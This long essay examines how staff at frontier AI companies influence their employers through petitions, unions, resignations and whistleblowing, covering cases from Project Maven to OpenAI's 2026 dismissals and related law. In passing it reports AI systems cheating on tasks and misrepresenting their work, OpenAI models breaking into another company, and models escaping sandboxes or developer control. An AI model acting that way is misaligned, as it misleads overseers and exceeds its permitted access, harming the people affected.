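Companies can also avoid disagreement by hiring people who share their mission. In SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate*, an Anthropic representative said that every candidate has a culture interview and that the company was comfortable turning away even top candidates who didn't share its mission. People who believe their employer is the safest place to build dangerous technology will be reluctant to leave, and managers know this. But they also care about safety, so a serious breach of the mission might provoke more resignations at Anthropic than at a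 company where most people came for the money. Axios reported that Dario Amodei has worried that recent recruits are joining Anthropic for the money. If they are, its staff may be becoming easier to satisfy with a raise.

Layoffs have hurt engineers less than most other technology workers. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) found that engineering hiring at 12 large technology companies was 11% below its 2019 level, compared with 25% for all jobs. Since ChatGPT's launch, the share of engineers who specialise in AI and machine learning has grown by 39%. However, the number of experienced candidates for each opening was the highest in a decade, and entry-level hiring at the large companies had fallen by about 65% since 2019. Applied engineers still have marketable skills, but managers can find plenty of other people who want their jobs.

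### When AI does the engineering

Belfield's analysis listed the technology of production among five economic factors that affect how well workers do against management. That technology has changed a great deal since 2020. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude completed 26% of the company's AI research and development with only high-level human supervision in August, up from 1% in March.

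The two figures measure different things, because writing code is only one part of the job. An engineer may spend a morning deciding what to build before Claude writes all of the code. The 26% is closer to a measure of how much Anthropic and its engineers need each other, although Anthropic calculated it using ratings from its own models. By that estimate, about three quarters of the work still needed closer human involvement.

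The pessimistic argument for staff is that automation reduces both *R* and *D*. If Dana leaves and an AI agent can take over her tasks the next morning, her threat to resign gives her almost no bargaining power. Eventually the same could happen to Ravi. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single frontier company's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands it employs now. The companies are aiming for this kind of automation. *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper 2026) describes a future in which AI systems do most of the work of building better ones, while people read the results and review reports. Axios reported that some researchers already expect their bargaining power to shrink and think their expertise will be worth this much only for a limited time.

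Others think the people who remain will matter more. SignalFire found that the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing it, and that the best-paid senior engineers now earn at least as much as directors. Axios also noticed that frontier companies were paying extraordinary sums for the few people who could direct research, even as they automated it. Companies still need those people. Chan and colleagues point out that current AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers could finish in hours or days.

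Being at a bottleneck gives staff more bargaining power only if few other people can do the work. Suppose ten engineers spend 80% of their time writing code and 20% reviewing it. If AI takes over all the writing, two people can review the same amount of code. When one of them leaves, the company loses half of its reviewing capacity, where before it would have lost a tenth. But eight former colleagues can do the same job and would probably want it. The reviewers could gain bargaining power later, if the eight move on and hardly anyone else understands the code. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that researchers who no longer do hands-on work may lose the detailed understanding they need to spot errors. The few who keep it would be very hard to replace, at least until an AI system can review as well as they do.

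Faster progress also means that a delay of the same length sets a company back further. In one scenario that Chan and colleagues describe, AI progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. A two-week pause would then set a company back as much as a 20-week pause does today. A research lead whose resignation would stop the work could still cause a loss that large, because the delay from their resignation would also set the company back further. The loss from the resignation of an engineer whose tasks an agent can take over would fall even further short of the loss from a pause.

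The most plausible result is a wider gap between the two groups. A small number of research leads and expert reviewers may keep or gain power for a few years, while most applied practitioners lose some of the little they had. That loss may matter beyond their careers, because company leaders currently need thousands of people to cooperate, and some of those people will notice and object if the leaders do something reckless. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* warns that with radically fewer researchers, decisions about dangerous capabilities could end up with "a handful of humans with limited internal or external checks". Chan and colleagues, who include senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, similarly warn that automating key state functions could mean fewer people have to agree before someone seizes power.

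Researchers who expect to become less valuable to their employers have good reason to ask now for lasting changes. A two-week delay is temporary, and management can rewrite a company policy, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring AI companies to report on the automation of their research to governments and outside auditors. If researchers use their bargaining power now to get their employers to support such a law, and it passes, it will still apply when the companies no longer need them.

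## Petitions, internal protest and unions

An engineer who can't win a concession alone may win it together with colleagues. In the invented example, refusing Dana would cost her employer an expected $100,000, far too little to justify a $20 million delay. If 200 engineers like her made the same demand, and a refusal made each of them 25% more likely to leave, the expected loss would reach $20 million. If each became only 1% more likely to leave, it would take 5,000 engineers to reach the same figure. A signature on a petition therefore matters much more when the signer might actually leave. A mass departure would also do more damage than this calculation shows, because a company that loses a whole team at once has nobody left to train the replacements.

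Demands like this usually develop in an internal chat or discussion group. At Google DeepMind in London, dozens of employees joined a staff discussion about a contract clause that bars them from criticising the company, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026). Some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*.

In a petition, an employee writes down a demand and colleagues sign it. The number of signatures shows managers how widespread the feeling is and gives the signers some protection, since a company can't easily fire 4,000 people for signing a letter. The organisers can add pressure by threatening to leave or to take the dispute to a journalist.

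Management can respond to a petition or protest by conceding, punishing the organisers or waiting. In July 2026, almost a hundred Google employees rallied outside the company's headquarters and delivered a petition with more than 4,500 signatures to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to TechNews' *Google 員工總部集會抗議，4,500 人連署要皮查伊給就業保障* (2026). They wanted Google to offer voluntary departures before any layoffs and to guarantee severance pay. Employees who fear losing their jobs are in a weak position to threaten to quit, so Google could wait at little risk.

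### Project Maven and what came after

Google's best-known staff protest was over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. Google had a contract to help with it. In spring 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that the company would never build technology for war. About a dozen people resigned. In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019, and a week later it published AI principles that included a pledge not to build weapons.

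There is a strong case that the staff caused Google's decision to leave Maven. They made a specific request and got most of it within about two months, and Google had shown no sign of wanting to leave before they objected. Most of them were ordinary employees. The protest had much less effect on what the Pentagon could do, because Google completed the existing contract and the Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers.

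Google dropped the pledge in February 2025, a little under seven years after making it. Its leaders cited global competition over AI and said that democracies should lead in AI. In April 2026 the company signed a classified agreement that lets the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful governmental purpose", according to The Next Web. Management had been able to remove the pledge that the 2018 signers won, and many of them had probably left Google by then.

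Google had also become less patient with protesters. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins at its offices in New York and California over Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. Google kept the contract and dismissed about 50 people, 28 of them within days. The company said they had disrupted the workplace, while the organisers said some of them had only been watching.

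It is hard to say which of the differences between the two protests mattered most. The sit-ins involved far fewer people, and occupying an office gave Google a disciplinary reason to fire participants, which signing a letter would not have done. Nimbus was also a much larger contract than Maven, and by then Google wanted more government business.

### The staff who defeated OpenAI's board

The most powerful staff action at any AI company so far supported a chief executive. On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Over 700 of about 770 employees soon signed a letter to the directors, calling them "incapable of overseeing" the company and demanding that they bring Altman back and resign (Abrams and Williams, 2023, *OpenAI uprising offers a critical lesson on maintaining employee confidence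 in leadership*). Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors left.

OpenAI's staff had almost every source of bargaining power at once. Microsoft had promised them jobs, and the chief executive of Salesforce had offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who joined his company. A mass departure would have destroyed OpenAI, and one researcher wrote that without Altman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern".

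This case is awkward for anyone who hopes that staff power will make AI safer. OpenAI's board had a duty to put the company's mission ahead of its investors, and it could enforce that duty mainly by removing the chief executive. Employees used their bargaining power to overturn the board's removal of Altman and replace most of its members. Whether or not the directors had judged Altman correctly, later directors know that staff may force them out if they try the same thing.

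The directors gave almost no warning and only a vague explanation, and the staff complained in their letter that the board had given no specific examples of what Altman had done wrong. Employees who believed in OpenAI's mission could reasonably think that the board was about to wreck it for no good reason.

The employees also had money at stake. Abrams and Williams noted that a planned deal to let them sell shares at a company valuation of $86 billion was essentially dead after the dismissal. Refusing to sign a letter also takes some courage once most of your colleagues have signed it. The 700 signatures are excellent evidence that the staff wanted Altman back, but they don't show how many signers had considered the board's concerns and found them mistaken.

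Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management professor, told reporters she hoped people would not conclude that strong board oversight is bad. She said a board "needs to be protected from pressures from outside". A board is harder to protect from the company's own staff, because no rule can stop employees from leaving together.

### Letters about the Pentagon

In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of its models. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI then signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their own leaders to refuse the same demands.

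The letter addressed a problem that no single company's staff could solve. If Anthropic refuses and a rival accepts, the Pentagon still gets what it wants and Anthropic loses the business. Staff at rival companies could help by making their own employers less willing to accept, but this only works if every employer refuses. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within days and said it respected similar limits. It added wording on domestic surveillance after an outcry from the public and some of its own staff. The signers may have helped improve the contract, but they didn't prevent it.

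Google's staff had even less success. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 600 of them opposed the company's Pentagon deal, but Google signed it anyway. The day after the announcement, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, began using sick leave and holiday to stop working, though a company that depends on its engineers can manage without one of them for a few weeks. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) calls this a personal sick-out.

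At Anthropic, staff and management started out on the same side. According to Curi, the company's researchers complicated the negotiations when it later tried to reach a deal with the Pentagon. She argues that any agreement an AI company makes with the government now also has to be acceptable to its top scientists. That seems true of Anthropic, where a concession on weapons might have led people to quit, but Google's contract suggests it isn't true of the whole industry.

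### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the largest joint statement by AI staff, came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company. It says that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. Because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

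The signers wanted the option to slow down later, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, but some news reports overstated their request as a call for a slowdown. Signers did not have to support a pause, which probably helped attract people with very different views. The number of signers reached 1,171, only 37 more than on the first day.

The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Google's head of AI safety, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Because company leaders signed alongside ordinary engineers, the statement is better understood as a message from much of the industry to Washington than as a protest against management.

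Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the employees' call for a slowdown. Anthropic said it was "glad to see broad agreement", and OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to government-led work, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Altman had suggested on a podcast the same day that AI development might need pacing. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond.

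These endorsements were easy to give, because the statement contained no demands on the companies. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, another AI company, wrote beside his signature that he would also like companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Including that as a demand would have made the statement a better test of how much the executives agreed with their staff.

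The government has since done only part of what the signers asked for. OpenAI signed an accord with the president in September, which a White House official mentioned to Curi when praising the company as a partner. An accord between a president and American companies may be useful, but the signers wanted an international effort because they thought neither companies nor countries would slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work later in the year. OpenAI already had reasons to do so in the break-in and its test results, so there is little need to credit the statement, although the statement may have made caution easier to defend.

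### Greg Brockman's second donation

Employees at OpenAI had a much narrower target that summer. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It had campaigned against state regulation of AI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, had given it $25 million. OpenAI says the donation was personal and that the company has never funded the group.

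The dispute built up over about five months:

- In May, employees pressed Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, to clarify the company's relationship with the group. One of them described the meeting as tense to the news site Transformer, which published the account in Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.
- On 1 June, the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave staff a preview of a blog post on the subject, according to Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, which draws on internal Slack messages. The published post stated that no outside political group spoke for OpenAI. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, welcomed it and added that he really disliked a lot of what he had heard about Leading the Future.
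- Days later, an affiliate of the group admitted that one of its contractors was behind several anonymous accounts on X.
- By mid-July, seven current employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports stricter safety rules, as Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*, reported.
- At the end of September, the news came out that Brockman had dropped a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million.

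The headline of Lovely's article credits the employees. The timing supports them, as does the open criticism of the group by several of them. But Brockman reportedly had doubts of his own, and learning that an affiliate's contractor had been running fake accounts could have put him off even without pressure from his colleagues. The staff probably made a decision he was already considering easier to take, or made the alternative more unpleasant. Their claim would be much stronger if there were a message from before May in which Brockman committed to the second donation.

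The June post gave staff less than it seemed to. Transformer found that Lehane had advised the group when it was starting up, which the post left out. The head of the group's affiliate had also described OpenAI as one of his project's funders and said that the corporate funders "all have a say". OpenAI and the group both deny that the company provided any money. Employees who ask management to clarify something should probably check the answer against outside reporting before counting it as a success.

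Brockman's decision did limited damage to the group, which had announced more than $100 million in backing. The second donation would have increased that total by less than a quarter. The two founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had given $25 million each, and the group kept Brockman's first donation.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers a day after the news about Brockman. Curi took this as a sign that the company would tolerate only limited dissent, but OpenAI rejects this interpretation.

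### Whether staff changed OpenAI's lobbying

The larger success that OpenAI's researchers claim is the company's turn towards supporting state regulation of AI.

The best evidence on internal protest comes from Illinois. In April 2026 OpenAI supported SB 3444, a bill that would have shielded AI developers from some liability for catastrophes if they met conditions such as publishing a safety plan. According to PPC Land, the company said the approach focused on reducing the most serious risks while keeping the technology available to people and businesses. Anthropic opposed the bill. OpenAI employees told management they were disappointed, and within weeks the company had dropped SB 3444 and endorsed SB 315, a much stronger bill that has since passed. SB 315 requires outside audits of AI developers and reporting similar to what California and New York already require. Politico's *Inside the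 next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* reported that Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that has often criticised OpenAI, said he was pleasantly surprised.

This claim is easier to check than most because OpenAI's earlier position was public, the staff objected to a particular bill, and the company reversed itself soon afterwards. But outsiders don't know when OpenAI began to consider SB 315. If Lehane's team drafted the endorsement before the May meeting, the staff deserve much less credit.

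The change also made business sense. OpenAI was taking a lot of criticism for SB 3444, a bill that experts told Fortune (2026) was unlikely to pass. Politico described a broader strategy, which Lehane calls "reverse federalism". With Congress deadlocked, OpenAI would try to get similar laws passed in several states and use them as a model for national rules. That requires supporting some state bills, and a state that already regulates AI is unlikely to choose the weakest one.

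Strict rules may help OpenAI. In August it proposed stronger security requirements for California, and the head of a company that makes AI control systems told Fortune (2026) that smaller developers could find these harder to afford. OpenAI later supported four California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

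Leading the Future changed its position at about the same time. Its affiliate endorsed SB 315 after the bill had passed, and the group endorsed New York's RAISE Act, although it had spent millions opposing the Act's sponsor, Alex Bores. OpenAI's researchers had no direct power over the group, so either it was following OpenAI or both were responding to the same political pressure. The second possibility weakens the researchers' claim, because the pressure might have changed OpenAI's position without them.

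OpenAI told Curi that its own technology drives its positions. This doesn't quite contradict the staff, who say only that they helped. Employees have a motive to claim influence, because they like to feel that staying at the company is worthwhile, and OpenAI has a motive to play it down, because a company that admits to giving way will get more demands. The business reasons explain well why OpenAI began to support state laws, but they explain less well why it abandoned a bill within weeks of an internal row about it. The staff probably made the change happen sooner and may have pushed OpenAI towards a stronger bill than it would otherwise have chosen.

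### The union at Google DeepMind

Most of these efforts ended when the dispute did. A union is meant to give employees lasting collective bargaining power, and the most advanced attempt to form one at a frontier AI company is at Google DeepMind's London office.

In spring 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition, which would allow the CWU and a second union, Unite, to negotiate for staff. Only people who had already joined the union could vote, so the figure does not measure support among all staff. The campaign grew largely out of anger about military work. A CWU officer told Computer Weekly that workers were in a strong position to demand that their employer stop "circling the ethical drain" of military contracts.

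Google refused to recognise the unions on 20 May but agreed to talks through a state-backed conciliation service. The two sides then had 20 working days to negotiate, a period they could extend, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). If the talks failed, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can force an employer to recognise a union.

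By 1 December the staff were preparing to vote on the union. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), a sympathetic account based on interviews with organisers, reports that the union will represent about 1,200 employees if more of them vote yes than no. If 601 people voted and 301 said yes, the union would win with the support of a quarter of the employees. The organisers hope that more than half of the staff will vote, since management would find it easier to ignore a union that most people hadn't voted on.

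The move to unionise DeepMind's UK staff aims to let employees refuse certain projects for ethical reasons, such as technology that could help a government kill civilians indiscriminately or carry out surveillance. DeepMind says the law gives a right to bargain only over matters like hours and holiday pay. In May, it had already described the request it was rejecting as one to bargain on "pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

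DeepMind seems to be right about the law. Britain's compulsory recognition procedure covers only pay, hours and holidays unless the employer agrees to more, so the unions could win the vote and still have no right to discuss a Pentagon contract. But recognition would give the staff elected representatives, regular meetings with management and a way to organise a strike. Liguori told Steinhorn that systems like Gemini need continuous maintenance and that AI companies can't withstand strikes, though she added that a strike wasn't close. Management might prefer to discuss military work voluntarily rather than risk one.

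The organisers also want a union in place soon, while DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace and before the company can claim that AI could do their jobs. An agreement on the right to refuse work on ethical grounds would also protect applied engineers, who have little chance of negotiating that right individually.

A new British law gives unions a right to enter workplaces, and Google will let another union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices, including the one at King's Cross (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). In the United States, only 3.7% of people in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that American staff worry more about AI's threat to humanity than about military contracts, but that this worry might be enough to start a union movement there.

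### Which demands succeed

| Demand | Case | Result | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a contract | Project Maven, 2018 | Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build weapons | Google dropped the promise after less than seven years |
| End a contract | Project Nimbus, 2024 | Google refused and dismissed about 50 people | No concession |
| Refuse a contract | Pentagon agreements, 2026 | OpenAI and Google both signed; OpenAI added some limits | Too early to tell |
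| Restore a leader | OpenAI, 2023 | Altman returned within five days | He still runs the company |
| Stop a donation | OpenAI, 2026 | Brockman dropped the second $25 million | About two months so far |
| Change a policy position | Illinois bills, 2026 | OpenAI switched to a stronger bill | The bill passed |
| Slow model development | *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Two companies endorsed the statement without promising to slow down | No commitment to keep |

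Dropping a donation saved Brockman $25 million, and OpenAI gave up little by switching which bill it supported. Contracts are harder to stop, and have become even harder since 2018 because military customers now matter more to AI companies. Slowing model development would be the biggest sacrifice, since the whole business depends on it. There is no well-documented case of a petition stopping a training run. The delays of 2026 followed incidents and test results.

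The 2023 letter doesn't fit this pattern, because the staff made an enormous demand and won. But they also had Altman, Microsoft and other investors on their side. Powerful allies may matter as much as the size of the demand. Brockman reportedly had his own doubts, and Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier* himself. Staff seem to do best when leadership is already divided or undecided, and badly when it is united against them, as Google's was over Nimbus. An engineer thinking of starting a petition would do well to find out first whether any executive privately agrees with it.

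### Should researchers steer public policy?

Some people in Washington resent the influence of AI companies' staff. Policymakers complained to Curi that the companies are difficult to negotiate with because they oppose a proposal at one moment and support it the next. Another objection is that a few thousand unelected, highly paid people, many of them in one part of California, could use their control over an important technology to block a policy that voters had chosen. If an elected government lawfully decides to use AI in its armed forces, it isn't obvious that an engineer in London should be able to prevent it.

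The staff can reply that nobody elected the executives or the donors either. If researchers keep quiet, Lehane and Leading the Future will still lobby. Leading the Future's announced backing was more than 460 times what the seven OpenAI employees had given to its opponents by July. Researchers also know things that legislators need to hear. Liguori argues that regulation can't succeed unless workers have the power to speak, because they see the technology change before anyone else does.

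That is a good argument for letting staff speak, but a weaker one for letting them decide. Knowing how a model behaves doesn't make someone an expert on war or elections, and the November 2023 letter shows that employees can have a large financial interest in the outcome. This objection is weakest against *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signers asked a government to build tools it could then choose whether to use. It is stronger when employees refuse work that a government has lawfully ordered. Even then, the government can usually find another supplier, as the Pentagon did after Maven, so the engineers who refuse decide only what they themselves will build.

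## Disclosing a concern or resigning

An employee who can't persuade a manager, even with colleagues' support, can take the concern to someone with more power or resign. Either step is harder to undo than signing a petition, and the law protects some forms of disclosure or resignation much better than others.

### Whom to tell

| Who hears about it | What they can do | Main risk to the employee | Legal protection in California |
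|---|---|---|---|
| Manager, safety team or company hotline | Fix the problem quickly | The report may reach the person who caused the problem | Good for a suspected breach of the law; for other dangers, only some staff and only catastrophic risks |
| The board | Overrule management | Management may work out who complained | Much the same |
| A regulator | Demand documents and seek penalties | A slow inquiry, and suspicion at work in the meantime | The same, and clearest here |
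| An outside evaluator | Check a technical claim | Dismissal for sharing confidential information | None written for this purpose |
| A journalist | Tell the public | Dismissal, possibly a lawsuit | Very little |
| The public, after resigning | Put pressure on the company | Loss of pay, unvested shares and inside knowledge | Confidentiality terms continue after the job ends |

It makes sense to raise most concerns inside the company first. A manager can fix a fault in days, the employee doesn't breach confidentiality, and anyone who hears about the concern later will ask whether the company had a chance to act. Going to the board bypasses a manager who is part of the problem, although directors will normally ask management for its account. Anonymity helps less than people expect in a small team, because if only five people saw a test result, the company can narrow the source of an anonymous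 report to those five.

An outside evaluator can check technical claims that most officials and journalists can't. But organisations such as METR see a company's records only with the company's permission, so they have to be careful with anything an employee tells them privately. Going to a journalist reaches the largest audience but leaves the employee with the least control over how the story comes out.

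A company that loses a critic to a silent resignation may never learn why.

### The law in December 2026

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for reporting, or use a contract to stop them from reporting, that it has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but they are protected even if it turns out to be wrong.

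SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only listed kinds of incident, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

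Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern, and brief directors and officers every quarter. If a dispute reaches court, the employee has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. This demanding standard helps employees a good deal, because companies rarely write down that they fired someone for complaining.

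A safety researcher clearly qualifies for SB 53's whistleblower protections. An applied engineer who builds product features probably doesn't, and has to rely on an older section of California's Labor Code, which protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency or a superior. That includes a suspected breach of SB 53, so an engineer who reports that the company has ignored its own published framework has some protection.

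New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, but it has no whistleblower section. Staff in New York rely on the state's general labour law, which is broader than California's in one important way. It protects employees, former employees and many contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. Workers usually have to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before they go to a public body.

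Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would extend similar protection to the whole country, including contractors. It covers reports of breaches of federal law, security vulnerabilities, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. Someone fired for such a report could complain to the Department of Labor, go to court if the department didn't decide within 180 days, and win reinstatement with double back pay. No contract could waive these rights.

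The EU's AI Office has run an anonymous online channel for reports about AI companies since November 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower rules have also covered breaches of the AI Act. An employee may report directly to the authorities, and the employer has to prove that any later punishment had another cause. The rules also protect someone who goes public if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the danger to the public is imminent. An engineer in San Francisco can also report to the AI Office, but would struggle to use European law to challenge a dismissal in California.

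Anthropic's staff gained another protection when the company listed its shares in November. Federal law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. If Anthropic told investors that its safeguards worked and an engineer had evidence that executives knew otherwise, the engineer could report that as suspected securities fraud.

### Conduct that is dangerous but legal

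Dana, the invented engineer with the homework chatbot, estimated that the new version would give distressed teenagers 60 dangerous answers a day. SB 53 doesn't help her, because no single incident would hurt more than 50 people and she doesn't hold a risk post. The Labor Code would help only if the company had broken a law. California requires operators of companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, to have a procedure for preventing conversations that encourage suicide. Dana could report a breach if her product counted as a companion chatbot and had no such procedure, but a homework helper probably doesn't count. Her protection therefore depends on the product's legal category, although the answers would be equally dangerous either way.

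Staff at frontier companies have a different difficulty, because they must show that a danger is specific before anything has happened. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing, according to a letter from members of Congress described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The break-in made the danger obvious, but until then a company lawyer could have called the warning a disagreement about engineering priorities.

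Since July 1999, British law has protected workers who disclose that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, even if no one has broken a law. This protection is useful to Google DeepMind's staff in London.

A reasonable objection to broad protection is that almost any dispute about AI can be described as a danger to the public, and companies hold secrets that competitors and foreign governments want. The phrase "substantial and specific danger", which American legislators borrowed from the rules for federal employees, is a compromise. It excludes a general fear that AI will end badly, but it ought to include a test result showing that a particular model escapes a particular kind of sandbox, even where no rule requires the company to fix the problem.

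### What the companies promise

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. Staff can use an anonymous hotline, and the policy also covers reports of suspected breaches of the company's Preparedness Framework. Anthropic has a procedure for reporting breaches of its own rules. In the same month, it added a promise not to use non-disparagement agreements (contract terms that forbid people to criticise the company) in a way that stops present or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. Google DeepMind staff were still objecting to a non-disparagement clause in 2026.

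The companies that signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice also accepted that a healthy safety culture includes not retaliating against workers who tell the authorities about serious risks from their models. This covers dangers that aren't illegal, so it is broader than most of the statutes, but it is much harder for an individual to enforce.

Under all these policies, the company investigates itself, and outsiders don't learn how many reports it received or what it did about them. Employees can still judge a policy partly by its text. A policy is more useful if it lets people bypass their own managers, accepts reports from former staff, and explains what staff may tell an outside evaluator. This last issue became a serious problem at OpenAI.

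### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. His exit papers would have barred him for life from criticising OpenAI and from revealing that the ban existed. Staff who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, even though he expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned.

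Jan Leike also resigned in mid-May. He and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who left at the same time, had led the superalignment team, which worked on how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it a fifth of what the company had secured. OpenAI broke up the team and moved its members to other groups.

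On the day Leike posted his criticism, the news site Vox revealed the exit agreements. Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Vox then published company documents containing the terms, some with Altman's signature. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, and released them from the non-disparagement terms unless those terms also bound the company.

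OpenAI's policy reversal is one of the clearest cases of employees changing a company's conduct. The old policy was in writing, the objection was to that exact policy, and OpenAI reversed it within days of the publicity. Nothing else explains the timing. Kokotajlo's refusal probably mattered because it left at least one former employee free to talk about the terms. But the change also required a journalist with leaked documents and a financial sacrifice that few people would be willing to make.

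In early June, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published the "right to warn" letter. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection deals with illegal conduct, while many of the dangers they worried about were not yet regulated. They asked the companies to accept four principles:

- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no punishing critics through their shares
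- an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- freedom to discuss risks publicly, as long as staff protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, a newsletter published that day, complained that the signers offered few details. Kokotajlo's only specific allegation in the New York Times was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it, though later accounts of OpenAI's 2023 board crisis describe an early test in India that went ahead before a joint safety review. Confidentiality agreements stopped the signers from giving more details. But as Platformer pointed out, they also said surprisingly little about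 what safe development would look like, which they could have described without revealing any secrets.

OpenAI agreed in its reply that rigorous debate was crucial, and it had set up its anonymous hotline. It never accepted the fourth principle, presumably because that would let each employee decide when the other routes had failed. In July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US securities regulator that the company's agreements could stop staff from reporting to the authorities. Grassley took up the complaint and introduced the federal whistleblower bill the following year. SB 53 now gives some staff part of what the signers wanted, including an anonymous channel and a right to report certain dangers that aren't illegal.

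OpenAI's staff can now leave and criticise the company without losing vested shares. OpenAI did not re-form its superalignment team, and the signers did not win a general right to share confidential evidence outside the company.

### The dismissals of October 2026

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, for an alleged leak. He said he had sent outside researchers a document about safety for feedback, with the sensitive parts removed, and that colleagues often did the same.

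On 1 October 2026, news came out that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak was the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni worked on it too. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases and had coined the term "pacing", which the *Pacing the Frontier* statement took up. All three had openly criticised the industry. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) quotes a post of 11 September in which Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy to be allowed to say so.

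OpenAI said its investigation confirmed that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. It also alleged a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The company later told Huo that each had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI has not said publicly which information they mishandled or which rules they broke.

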